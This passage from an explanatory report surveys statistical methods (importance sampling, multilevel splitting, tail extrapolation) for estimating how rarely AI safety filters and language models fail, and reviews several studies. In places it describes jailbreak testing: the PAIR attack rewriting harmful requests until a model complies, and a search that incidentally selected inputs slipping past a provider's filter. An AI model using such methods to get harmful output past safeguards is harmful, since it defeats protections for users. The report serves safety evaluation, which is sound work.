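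The navigation assistant from earlier fails on 2 of 48 feature combinations, both slangy requests for highly rated bakeries. If the tester starts with all combinations equally likely, 4% of the tests fail at first. Kim and colleagues run ten rounds and shift the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way toward the failures found in each round. With these settings, if every round finds failures, the share of tests that fail would rise to about 47% on average. Drawing 10% of the tests from the original distribution would reduce it to 43%.

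This version of the method treats features as independent, which makes the probabilities easy to calculate but can waste tests. If an assistant failed only on slangy requests for bakeries and polite requests for cafés, and equally often on both, the proposal would also produce polite requests for bakeries and slangy requests for cafés. The estimate would still be unbiased, but about half the tests would go to combinations on which the assistant never fails.

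The cross-entropy method also needs failures to learn from, and a batch without any leaves the proposal unchanged. If the tester of the hypothetical filter started from real traffic, a batch of 1,000 tests would contain no failure 97% of the time. A genetic search can supply the first failures. (Multilevel splitting avoids the problem differently, by estimating a series of less rare steps.)

### Learning from weaker systems

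*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) combined failure search with importance sampling to test two agents trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. One drove a simulated car, and the other kept a simulated human body from falling over. After 300,000 training episodes, the second agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, which was too rare for a program to learn what caused the falls.

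Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a predictor on failures from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often. The predictor estimates the chance of failure from a starting condition, such as the shape of a track or the body's initial posture. They then drew many starting conditions and tested the agent on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. The median number of episodes needed to find a failure dropped from 1,000 to 5 for the car and from 110,000 to 33 for the body.

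These figures cover only finding one failure. To estimate the rate, Uesato and colleagues drew starting conditions from the real distribution and accepted each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted chance of failure. They ran the agent only on the accepted conditions and weighted each failure by the average acceptance probability divided by that condition's own acceptance probability. They estimated the average from many extra draws, which took little compute. They report that this made rate estimation practical for the simulated body, where naive sampling would have taken more compute than training the agent.

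The same procedure would suit a developer with access to traffic, because it doesn't require a formula for the deployment distribution. The developer only has to draw real requests and score them. With a perfect predictor, 1,000 tests of the hypothetical filter would require scoring about 5.8 million requests. Scoring them with a small model takes much less compute than generating and judging an answer to each.

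An imperfect predictor makes the estimate less precise but not biased, as long as it never gives a score of zero to a request on which the filter could fail. A score very close to zero has almost the same effect as zero, because testing will probably miss the failure. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like those of its predecessors. This could well happen with a safety filter, because developers retrain filters on the failures of earlier versions.

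### Checking estimates against known rates

A method for estimating very rare failures is hard to check, because the true rate is usually unknown. Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, avoided this problem by using tiny language models with one, two or four layers. They generated random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code, and estimated how often a model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) would be one particular token. They established the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then tested their methods on tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, using only 65,536 runs of the model per estimate. With that many runs, naive sampling would nearly always find no instances of the token.

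They tried two versions of importance sampling. One adjusts each input token's probability separately, according to how much the token favours the target. The other changes inputs step by step and can account for tokens that matter only in combination. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because combinations matter more in larger models.

They compared both with activation extrapolation, which runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to its internal activations or output scores, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target. The better of its two versions splits the model's final internal state into two parts and assumes they vary independently. It can then pair every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs yield 4.3 billion artificial samples. The simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap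 between the target's score and the highest score.

Both importance sampling methods were more accurate on average than both extrapolation methods, and the bell curve method was barely better than always guessing the same constant. But Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because it doesn't have to find a failure first. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns an input into a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

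The comparison is somewhat favourable to all the methods because Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before scoring them, using a curve fitted to other tokens whose true probabilities they knew. Someone testing a safety filter would have no known probabilities to fit such a curve to. The study also covers only single-token outputs and artificial inputs in which each token is independent of the others, and these are very different from harmful answers to real requests.

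Kim and colleagues worked with larger models and more natural text. They varied the names and numbers in templates for school mathematics problems, producing about 100,000 versions of each template. They had run the models on all the versions in advance, so they could check each estimate. The failures were highly concentrated. On one template, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, involved the fraction 2/7.

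The cross-entropy method used this concentration to reduce the number of test problems needed, but the size of the reduction varied widely. The largest was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template. The next largest for any combination of model and template was 17-fold, and some settings showed no reduction.

The size of the gain depended on how many answers the model gave to each problem. Kim and colleagues had it answer several times and counted a failure only if the majority answer was wrong. Majority voting removes occasional slips and leaves the problems that a model consistently gets wrong, which are easier to target. The 156-fold gain came with 16 answers per problem. With four answers, the gain on the same template was at most 1.3-fold, and gains across all templates tested ranged from none to 6.4-fold. A chatbot's users receive only one answer, so the smaller gains are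 probably a better guide to safety filters. Kim and colleagues say that the method may be less effective without voting.

The gains also come only from settings in which at least 98 of 100 repeated intervals contained the true rate. This makes the comparison with naive sampling fair, but a tester who doesn't know the true rate can't check which settings meet that standard. The paper's title includes "five nines", which would mean one failure in 100,000 (0.001%), but the example rates that Kim and colleagues discuss run from 0.0254% to 2.59%. For models that never failed on a template, they report only an upper limit of 0.00053%.

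### Making rare answers more common

Choosing requests well doesn't help much if the filter has only a tiny chance of failing on each one. Suppose the hypothetical filter failed on one in a million type B requests instead of one in 50. Even testing only type B requests, the tester would need about 100 million of them to get the standard error down to 10% of the failure rate. Importance sampling can still help if the tester applies it to the model's answers instead of the requests.

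Angell and colleagues did this for the 313 harmful requests described earlier. Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B, like Llama-3.1-8B, gave harmful answers mainly after repeated sampling. With 10,000 sampled answers instead of the single most likely one, the share of requests with a harmful answer rose from 1% to 27% for Phi-4 and from 0.3% to 18% for Olmo-3-7B.

A tester can estimate the probability of a harmful answer without sampling 10,000 times by drawing answers from a modified copy of the model that refuses less often. A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, so the tester can calculate the exact probability of a whole answer under both the original and the copy. The answer's importance weight is its probability under the original divided by its probability under the copy. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer gets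 a weight of 1/1,000.

The copy must not differ too much from the original. If it writes harmful answers in a style that the original would hardly ever use, most of the weights are close to zero, and a few rare answers in the original's own style dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore blended the copy with the original to various degrees and used the cross-entropy method, on a tenth of the requests, to choose the version closest to the ideal, which would produce only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original does. Every answer would then have the same weight, so the estimate would have no variance, but nobody can construct this ideal version without already knowing the failure rate.

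The estimates matched those from naive sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also tested the method on flattery and invented facts, using 20 harmless questions for each. It worked for both, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two.

However, the check against naive sampling covers only fairly common failures. Angell and colleagues compared the methods only on requests for which at least one of 10,000 answers was harmful. For Phi-4, this excludes 73% of the requests. They also estimate much smaller probabilities, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. Getting 10,000 harmless answers doesn't show whether the probability is 5 in a trillion or 1 in 10,000, so the smaller estimate depends entirely on the assumption that the modified copy didn't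 miss a more likely way of answering harmfully.

Rewording a request can also greatly change its estimated probability of producing a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. One rewording of the Phi-4 request raised the estimate from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. If users chose among the original and its 25 rewordings equally often, the average would be at least 6 in 100,000, over ten million times the estimate for the original wording. Rewording also had a large effect when they sampled answers directly, drawing 100 answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 100 requests. Only 11% of the original requests produced a harmful answer, compared with 61% when each was replaced by its rewording with the highest estimated risk.

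A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to a whole type of request. Angell and colleagues also extrapolate from their estimates to untested requests, but this involves further assumptions about the distribution of requests.

Angell and colleagues' method needs access to the model's internal parameters, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. A developer can, but the study covers only small models answering without extended reasoning in single-turn conversations. The safety filter in the study was each model's trained refusal. In principle, a developer could include a separate classifier by counting an answer as a failure only if it is harmful and the classifier lets it through. The modified copy of the model would then need to produce answers that the classifier tends to miss. They did not test this approach.

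### Rarer events, looser accuracy

Yang and colleagues studied events with probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. They also sampled from a modified copy of the model, but they trained it for each event with a score that rises as the event becomes more likely. This training required no examples of the event, whereas Angell and colleagues needed some harmful answers to tune their copy.

The events are harmless stand-ins, such as a chosen token appearing in a short continuation of "Once upon a time". Yang and colleagues could calculate reliable reference probabilities for these events from the model's next-token probabilities, even for tokens that never appeared in a sample. They studied 319 events on the 2019 model GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion parameters.

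For single-token events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method reduced computation on GPT-2 by an average factor of more than 800, counting the computation used to train the copy. With 50-token continuations, it needed about 1,100 samples after training, while naive sampling needed 92 million.

These figures are for a loose standard of accuracy, which requires 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true value. An estimate for the hypothetical filter could be as low as 3 in a million or as high as 3 in 10,000 and still meet this standard. The saving in samples shrank as Yang and colleagues required more accuracy.

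The saving was also much smaller for more complex events. When three tokens had to appear in a set order, the largest saving in computation was 35-fold, and when they could appear in any order it was 11-fold. When these events had probabilities above about 1 in 10,000, training the copy took more computation than it saved. A harmful answer can take far more forms than three tokens in any order, so the 800-fold figure may not apply to safety filters.

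The training score also has to favour all the ways a failure can happen. If it favours only some, training can make the others even less likely to appear among the samples. Yang and colleagues consider this worse than a score that is too broad, which only wastes samples on answers that are not failures.

### Rare requests and rare answers together

These studies measure two kinds of rarity. A failure can be rare because few users send the requests that cause it, or because the model rarely answers those requests harmfully.

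| Study | What the tests vary | What counts as the rare event |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Starting conditions, the equivalent of requests | A crash or a fall |
| Wu and Hilton | Requests | A chosen token as the model's top choice |
| Kim and colleagues | Requests | A wrong majority answer to a mathematics problem |
| Angell and colleagues | Answers to a fixed request | A harmful, flattering or invented answer |
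| Yang and colleagues | Answers to a fixed request | Chosen tokens or a high profanity score |

The deployment failure rate depends on both. In principle, a developer can draw requests from one proposal distribution and answers from another, and multiply the two weights. A failure on request x with answer y then counts for

[ D(x) / Q(x) ] · [ P(y | x) / P′(y | x) ]

where P is the probability of the answer under the original model and P′ is its probability under the modified copy.

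The second ratio is worth using only when the failure probability per query is low. Type A requests fail 10% of the time, so a tester who has found them doesn't need a modified copy. The product of the two ratios can also vary more than either ratio alone, and testing can now miss a failure either because the requests leave it out or because the copy rarely produces it.

None of the five studies applied both ratios to harmful answers under a realistic mix of requests. Angell and colleagues suggest combining their estimates with methods like Wu and Hilton's, and say that modeling ordinary users' requests would be a valuable next step.

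## Can a search keep track of probability as it goes?

Importance sampling needs a second stage of fresh tests because a genetic search doesn't record how probable its tests are. Multilevel splitting tracks probability during the search. Like a genetic search, it keeps the tests that came closest to failure, copies them, varies the copies and repeats. But it starts with tests drawn from the deployment distribution, restricts how the copies may vary, and records the share of tests kept in each round. The product of these shares estimates the deployment failure rate.

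The method dates from the 1950s, according to *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015). In 2001, Au and Beck published a version called subset simulation, which engineers use to estimate how often structures fail. Subset simulation and adaptive multilevel splitting both set their thresholds during the run, and *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) treats them as one method.

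### A run in five rounds

If every failure scores above some threshold, then

P(failure) = P(score above threshold) · P(failure, given a score above threshold)

Both factors are larger than their product, so both are easier to measure. Splitting applies this rule repeatedly with rising thresholds. Each sample is a request together with the answer it received, and the score measures how close the answer came to being a failure. A run with 1,000 samples per round goes as follows:

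1. Draw 1,000 requests from the deployment distribution, run them and score the answers.
2. Keep the 100 samples with the highest scores. The lowest score among them becomes the threshold, and the pass fraction is one tenth.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 samples again.
4. Vary the copies by random changes that keep them above the threshold and preserve the mix of requests found there in real use.
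5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until at least a tenth of the samples are failures, then multiply all the pass fractions, including the final share of failures.

Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000. A tenth of traffic is above the first threshold, a hundredth is above the second, and so on. In the fifth round, a tenth of the samples are failures, so the estimate is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

With independent samples, a pass fraction of one tenth measured on 1,000 samples has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. Over five rounds, these variances add up to 0.045, so the standard error is about 21% of the failure rate. Naive sampling would need about 2.2 million tests for the same precision. Splitting needs 1,000 tests in the first round and 900 in each of the others, because the 100 survivors of the previous round already have scores. The total is 4,600 tests, almost 500 times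 fewer than naive sampling needs. If failures were ten times rarer, splitting would need one more round of 900 tests, while naive sampling would need ten times as many tests.

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased if the thresholds are fixed in advance and the samples are ideal independent draws. Choosing thresholds during the run adds a small bias, which shrinks as the number of samples grows.

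### What a genetic algorithm does differently

Mathematicians have noticed that the two methods look alike. *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2018) cites a 2006 paper by Cérou, Del Moral and colleagues titled *Genetic Genealogical Models in Rare Event Analysis*.

| Step | Genetic search | Multilevel splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Draws random combinations from the tester's list | Draws requests from the deployment distribution |
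| Selection | Keeps the winners of tournaments | Keeps everything above a threshold and records the share |
| Copying | Gives better tests more offspring | Gives all survivors the same number of copies on average |
| Variation | Uses crossover and mutation | Uses only changes that preserve the target distribution |
| Duplicates | Often removes them | Keeps them |
| Result | A list of failures | Failures and an estimate of their probability |

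The restriction on variation matters most, because mutation can make a sample unrepresentative of real use before any selection takes place. Suppose 80% of real requests to the navigation assistant from earlier are polite, 15% are neutral and 5% are slangy. A mutation replaces a request's tone with one of the other two at random. If we mutate every request in a representative sample once, 47.5% of the requests are then slangy. With repeated mutation, each tone approaches a third of the sample.

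The Metropolis rule corrects this by accepting or rejecting each change. If the new tone is at least as common in real use as the old one, the program accepts the change. If it is rarer, the program accepts with a probability equal to the new tone's share divided by the old tone's, which is 5/80, or 6.25%, for a change from polite to slangy. Suppose 800 requests in a sample of 1,000 are polite, and mutation proposes to make 400 of them slangy. The program accepts 25 of these changes. It also accepts all 25 proposals to make slangy requests polite, so the share of slangy requests stays the same on average.

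Splitting also rejects any change that takes a sample below the current threshold. The samples then keep the proportions that requests above the threshold have in real use. After a rejection, splitting keeps the old sample and counts it again. STELLAR would delete the repeat as a near-duplicate, which would distort the estimate here because the number of copies reflects probability.

Crossover causes a different distortion. Suppose half of the requests above a threshold are slangy requests for bars and half are polite requests for restaurants. Swapping tones between a parent of each kind produces a slangy request for restaurants and a polite request for bars, which may rarely occur in use. A program could in principle correct for this by applying the accept-or-reject step to both parents and both children at once, but the language model studies below don't use crossover.

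The accept-or-reject step requires only the ratio of two probabilities, but even that is hard to calculate for requests in ordinary language. The tester can avoid the calculation by drawing the change from the right distribution. For example, a program can cut an answer in half and have the model write a new ending. The model produces endings with the correct probabilities, so the program only has to check that the new answer stays above the threshold.

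Splitting also handles chance failures better. A genetic search may keep a request because the filter failed on it once by chance. In splitting, each sample includes both the request and its answer, so the estimated probability accounts for that chance.

### When copies stay too similar

The 21% standard error assumes independent samples, but after the first round all 1,000 samples descend from 100 survivors. Small random changes leave the copies similar to their parents, and the program rejects most large changes, which leaves those copies identical to their parents.

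If the 1,000 samples in each later round are worth only 250 independent ones, the standard error rises from 21% to 39%. If they are worth only 100, as they would be if the copies added no information, it rises to 61%. A tester who treats all the samples as independent would still report 21%.

When a system can fail in several separate ways, the survivors can also get trapped in one region and make the estimate inaccurate. Kanjilal and Bect (2026) describe this problem in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* and address it by choosing intermediate thresholds that keep samples in several directions.

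### When the score misleads

This can go badly wrong with the hypothetical filter from earlier, where type A requests cause 1 failure per 100,000 requests and type B requests cause 2. Suppose the score rises gradually as requests become more like type A. Type B requests get a firm refusal unless they cause a failure, so they score no higher than harmless traffic, and small changes to other requests don't lead to them.

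A first round of 1,000 samples has a 98% chance of containing no type B failure. In that case, the search follows the rising scores to type A and reports about 1 in 100,000, a third of the true rate. In the other 2% of runs, the first round includes a type B failure, which passes every threshold. Its copies soon make up a tenth of the samples, and the run reports about 1 in 1,000. The average over many runs is still the true rate of 3 in 100,000, but no single run reports a rate close to that. Most runs agree with one another, so repeating the estimate a few times would probably make the tester more confident in the wrong number.

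Splitting also gains nothing over naive sampling if the filter returns only "blocked" or "allowed", because there are then no intermediate thresholds.

### A precedent in image recognition

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2019) applied adaptive multilevel splitting to image classifiers to estimate how likely a random disturbance of an image is to cause a misclassification. The program changed the images directly in random steps, using a rule to accept or reject each one. This works well for images because a pixel can change by a tiny amount, whereas replacing a single word can change the meaning of a whole request.

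In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on handwritten digits, which shows how much the estimate's accuracy depends on the score. They disturbed each of 100 images a million times to establish the true misclassification rate, which averaged 0.40%. Conventional subset simulation estimated 0.96%, an error they attributed to intermediate thresholds that were too loose. They then trained a separate network to represent images numerically so that failures lie apart from other cases, and scored each image by how close its representation was to those of known failures. With this score, the average estimate was within 0.3% of the true average.

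However, they had picked the five best scoring methods from a larger set by comparing estimates with known rates on 50 other images. A safety tester has no known rates to use this way. A rate of 0.4% is also high enough for naive sampling to measure with a 10% relative standard error in about 25,000 tests.

### Varying the answer

Two of the 2026 studies on language models keep the request fixed and vary the answer. Both therefore estimate a per-query failure probability.

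In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use a Markov chain instead of thresholds. Each sample in the chain is a variation on the one before. The model was TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, and the rare event was a story that was very hard to read. The program starts from a 100-token story, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new story by a rule that favours harder text. Dorman and colleagues ran the chain with ten strengths of this preference, then did the same with a preference for easier text. Because they chose the preference, they could weight the stories to recover the original distribution, as in importance sampling.

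For comparison, Dorman and colleagues drew about 4.2 million stories directly, using roughly the same number of generated tokens. The chains reached stories orders of magnitude rarer than any the direct sample could show, and gave narrower intervals for the rare ones that both methods found. But there is nothing to check the estimates for the rarest stories against. When the researchers compared the full chains with half-length versions, some of those estimates differed by nearly their whole value. They conclude that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

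They also warn that if a property is absent from nearly all answers, the chain needs a smoothly varying substitute to guide it. Harmfulness is such a property when the model is well trained. Readability is an easier case because every text has some level of it.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of splitting that needs no accept-or-reject step. The model writes many answers in parallel, and the program pauses at set points to group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies answers in small groups and drops answers from large ones.

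Each answer carries a weight, so the copying doesn't distort the estimate. Suppose eight unfinished answers each have a weight of 1/8, and only one looks likely to turn harmful. The program replaces that one with four copies that weigh 1/32 each. It replaces the other seven with four drawn from among them, which weigh 7/32 each, so the total weight is still 1. The model then continues each copy separately. The estimate is the total weight of the finished answers that are failures. It is unbiased however the program groups the answers, but poor grouping makes it less precise.

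Liu and colleagues tested this on toxic stories from TinyStories-33M, a slightly larger relative of the model that Dorman and colleagues used. For one story opening, about a million direct samples gave a toxicity rate of 1.24 in 100,000. The table compares single runs of 14,336 answers each. The gain is the number of direct samples needed for the same precision, divided by the number of answers in the run.

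| How the program groups unfinished stories | Standard deviation per 100,000 | Gain over naive sampling |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.0 | 0.18 |
| By toxicity score | 4.8 | 0.38 |
| By the model's internal state at first, then by toxicity score | 2.0 | 2.2 |

Choosing which stories to copy by toxicity score alone gave a worse estimate than naive sampling. The first few words of a story rarely show whether it will turn toxic, so the program copied the wrong ones. The model's internal state predicted toxicity better early in a story, but the error in a typical run was still larger than the rate being estimated. The average of 40 runs of the best version was within about 4% of the direct estimate, though this is partly luck because the direct estimate is based on only 13 toxic stories.

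They also measured how often Llama-3.1-8B answers harmful requests. Here each run had 1,024 answers, and 10,000 direct samples supplied the reference rates.

| Category of request | Reference rate | Estimate from splitting | Spread of single runs | Expected spread with naive sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% | 0.52 points | 0.50 points |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% | 0.76 points | 0.60 points |
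| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% | 0.07 points | 0.16 points |

The last column is calculated from the reference rates. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, as they are for the stories, splitting did better than naive sampling only on the rarest of the three events. Each spread comes from five runs, so this is weak evidence either way, but it fits the theory, which predicts little benefit when failures are common.

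A more practical advantage is that the samples remain usable if the tester changes the definition of a failure. Importance sampling draws from a distribution built for the old definition, and that distribution may rarely produce the answers that only the new definition counts as failures. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after the run, two importance sampling methods underestimated the new failure rate by about 60%. Their best-grouped versions were off by 1% to 2%.

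### Varying the request

Testers who vary requests need a distribution of requests simple enough for the accept-or-reject step. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues constructed one in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). Their program draws 200 random numbers from bell curves, and a fixed formula turns them into a string of 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a small open model. The program can then vary the numbers slightly and calculate exactly how probable the new ones are. It needs only the tested model's answers, so it also works on closed models.

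The events were answers of at least 20,000 tokens and answers that consist almost entirely of repetition. These waste computing power but aren't safety failures. Each full run used 1,000 samples per round and a pass fraction of one tenth, as in the example above. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, thresholds at 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens each kept a tenth of the samples. In the last round, 33.5% of the answers reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate is 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 3.4 in 10,000, from 3,700 tests. In the ideal case, its standard error would be 17%, and naive sampling would need about 103,000 tests to match it.

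The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the strings drawn at the start of this run, but only about 30% in the last round. A blocked string can't produce a long answer, so the search for long answers also selected strings that got past the filter.

Eshra and colleagues checked their method against direct sampling in four settings, with five runs in each. In all four, the average estimate fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They don't claim accuracy for events rarer than those they checked.

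The more serious limitation is that the estimate depends on the distribution of requests. For one model, Nemotron Nano, the estimated chance of an over-long answer was 54.5% when the tokens came from its own vocabulary and 0.93% when they came from another model's. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are for comparing models under the same conditions and don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

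Wang and colleagues came closer to the question of safety filters in the second part of *SCARCE*. They used PAIR, an automated attack in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request to get another to comply. The target was Llama-3.1-8B, and the judge was Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful content. Their data cover 2,016 requests, about half of them harmful, with 20 turns of attack on each. The tests therefore vary whole conversations, both requests and answers. The method uses the judge's internal state, so the tester needs full access to the judge but not to the target.

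The attack succeeded in 5% to 25% of cases, depending on the turn, which isn't rare. Wang and colleagues obtained small rates by multiplying these success rates by an assumed share of users who are attackers. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker, the rates become 5 to 25 in 100,000. They report that the splitting estimates were within 2.6% of the reference rates on average, but the reference rates are uncertain by about 28%.

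There is a further reason for caution about the 2.6%. The splitting procedure estimated how often the judge's internal state falls in a region typical of jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues then converted this into a jailbreak rate:

jailbreak rate = rate of falling in the region · precision / recall

Precision is the share of cases in the region that are jailbreaks, and recall is the share of jailbreaks that fall in the region. Measuring them requires labelled jailbreaks from the same distribution, and a tester with enough of those could calculate the jailbreak rate directly. When Wang and colleagues switched to another kind of attack but kept the old precision and recall, the error was about 42%. It fell to 2.9% after they measured both again.

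They also prove that, with 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability, even if the tester stops the run early. If a run reports 1 in 100,000, the true rate is probably at least 1 in 2 million. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs an upper limit on the true rate, and this guarantee doesn't provide one.

### Splitting inside the model

Small changes to text are hard to make, so Parulekar and Liu (2026) vary the model's internal activations instead in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They use the same small models, artificial inputs and single-token events as Wu and Hilton. Their method's score is the gap between the model's score for the target token and its highest score for any other token. This gap varies smoothly with the activations.

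The method first runs ordinary inputs through the model and fits a distribution to the resulting activations. Splitting then draws samples from this distribution, using an accept-or-reject step to preserve it. The estimate can be no more accurate than the fitted distribution. The search can also reach activations that no text would produce, and so count failures that no user could cause. The method requires full access to the model.

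This is the only one of the language model studies to check estimates down to 1 in a billion. The reference rates are also noisy at that level, because a token that rare would appear only about four times in the 4.3 billion reference samples, giving a standard error of about 48%. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling on inputs often found no examples and returned zero. Wu and Hilton's better extrapolation method, which recombines parts of activations, tended to overestimate. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

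Which method is better depends on how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Parulekar and Liu propose a penalty that makes this choice explicit. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

penalty = ∫ (t − q) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how heavily low estimates are penalized relative to high ones. At α = 1.5, estimates ten times too high and ten times too low receive about the same penalty. At α = 2, the penalty for the low estimate is almost five times as large as for the high one.

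With α = 1.5, splitting had the lowest penalty on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the extrapolation method on the two-layer model. With α = 2, the extrapolation method did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. A developer who considers an undetected risk much worse than a false alarm might reasonably prefer the extrapolation method, even though it is less accurate.

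### How rare, and how harmful

The table compares the five language model studies. The fourth column gives the rarest events for which the researchers could compare their probability estimates with direct sampling.

| Study | What varies | Access needed | Rarest event checked | Safety failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorman and colleagues | Answers | Completions only | Limited by 4.2 million direct samples | No, hard-to-read stories |
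| Wang and colleagues | Attack conversations | Judge's internal state | 5% to 25%, before multiplying by the share of attackers | Yes, jailbreaks |
| Parulekar and Liu | Internal activations | Full access | 1 in a billion | No, a chosen token |
| Eshra and colleagues | Requests | Answers only | A few in 10,000 at best | No, long or repetitive answers |
| Liu and colleagues | Answers | Model's internal state | 1 in 100,000 for toxic stories, 1 in 400 for jailbreaks | Yes |

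The rarest events checked were the least like real safety failures. The lowest rate anyone checked for harmful answers from a safety-trained model was 0.25%, about 80 times the hypothetical filter's failure rate in deployment. The toxic stories were far rarer, but they came from a tiny model that had not been trained to refuse.

None of the five studies drew its requests from real traffic. A developer could use real traffic in the first round, but later rounds also need a way to vary those requests without changing how common each kind is. Eshra and colleagues could vary requests this way only because they had invented the distribution themselves.

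## Can failure rates be extrapolated from near-failures?

Tail extrapolation can estimate how often failures occur without producing any, unlike importance sampling and multilevel splitting. The tester scores how close each of a few hundred or a few thousand requests comes to causing a failure, fits a line to the highest scores, and extends it to requests rarer than any in the test. In the main experiments, most forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the forecast doesn't cover kinds of requests that the test left out, and for one model tested on real user prompts, the typical forecast was over 200 times too low.

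### Extending a line

Jones and colleagues measure closeness to failure by the per-query failure probability p, which they convert into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

A higher p gives a higher score. Any score converts back into a probability between 0 and 1, so extending a line of scores can't produce an impossible probability.

The requests come from a random sample, so a request's rank shows roughly how rare it is. In a test of 1,000 requests, about 1 in 1,000 is at least as risky as the highest-scoring one, and about 1 in 100 is at least as risky as the tenth. Jones and colleagues plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of these frequencies, fit a straight line, and extend it to rarer requests.

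For example, suppose the 1-in-100 request has a p of 0.001 and the 1-in-1,000 request has a p of 0.01. Then −log p shrinks by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. Equal steps in the score correspond to equal proportional changes in −log p, so if the line is straight, −log p shrinks by another third with each further tenfold step in rarity.

| Rarity of the request | −log p | Score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
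| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | −1.53 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | −1.12 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | −0.72 | 0.13 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.36 | −0.31 | 0.26 |

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three patterns once it is suitably rescaled. In one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the share of values above a high score x is approximately

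share above x ≈ e^(−(x − μ)/β)

where μ and β are constants. The logarithm of this share is −(x − μ)/β, which is a straight line in x. In the other two patterns, the line would bend.

Jones and colleagues give only an intuitive argument for why these scores should follow the Gumbel pattern. The logarithm of a language model's error falls predictably as the logarithm of its training computation grows. Picking the riskiest request from an ever larger set is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar law. This argument makes the line worth trying, but only experiments can show whether it holds.

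### Three forecasts and the failure rate

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities:

- The **worst-query risk** is the highest p among n requests. In the example, it is about 0.13 for 100,000 requests.
- The **behaviour frequency** is the share of requests with a p above some threshold. In the example, about 1 in 50,000 requests has a p above 0.1.
- The **aggregate risk** is, as before, the chance of at least one failure in n requests. They calculate it by drawing values of p at random, using the measured values for common requests and the line for rarer ones.

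Only the aggregate risk can be converted directly to the deployment failure rate r. If the n requests are random draws from real traffic, the aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, which a developer can solve for r. The developer can instead average p over the measured and forecast requests. The table shows this average for the riskiest 1% of requests in the example.

| Rarity of the requests | Failures per 100,000 requests |
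|---|---|
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 2.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 0.6 |
| Rarer than 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 |
| Total | 5.0 |

The other 99% of requests would add somewhat more. Half of the total comes from requests common enough to appear in a test of 1,000, and the rarest contribute very little. So if the line is roughly right, an error at its far end matters much less for the failure rate than for the worst-query risk.

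The other two forecasts, worst-query risk and behaviour frequency, are poor substitutes for the failure rate. The worst-query risk for 100,000 requests is about 2,600 times the total in the table. The behaviour frequency leaves out most of the failures, because requests with a p above 0.1 cause only about 6% of that total.

### How accurate the forecasts were

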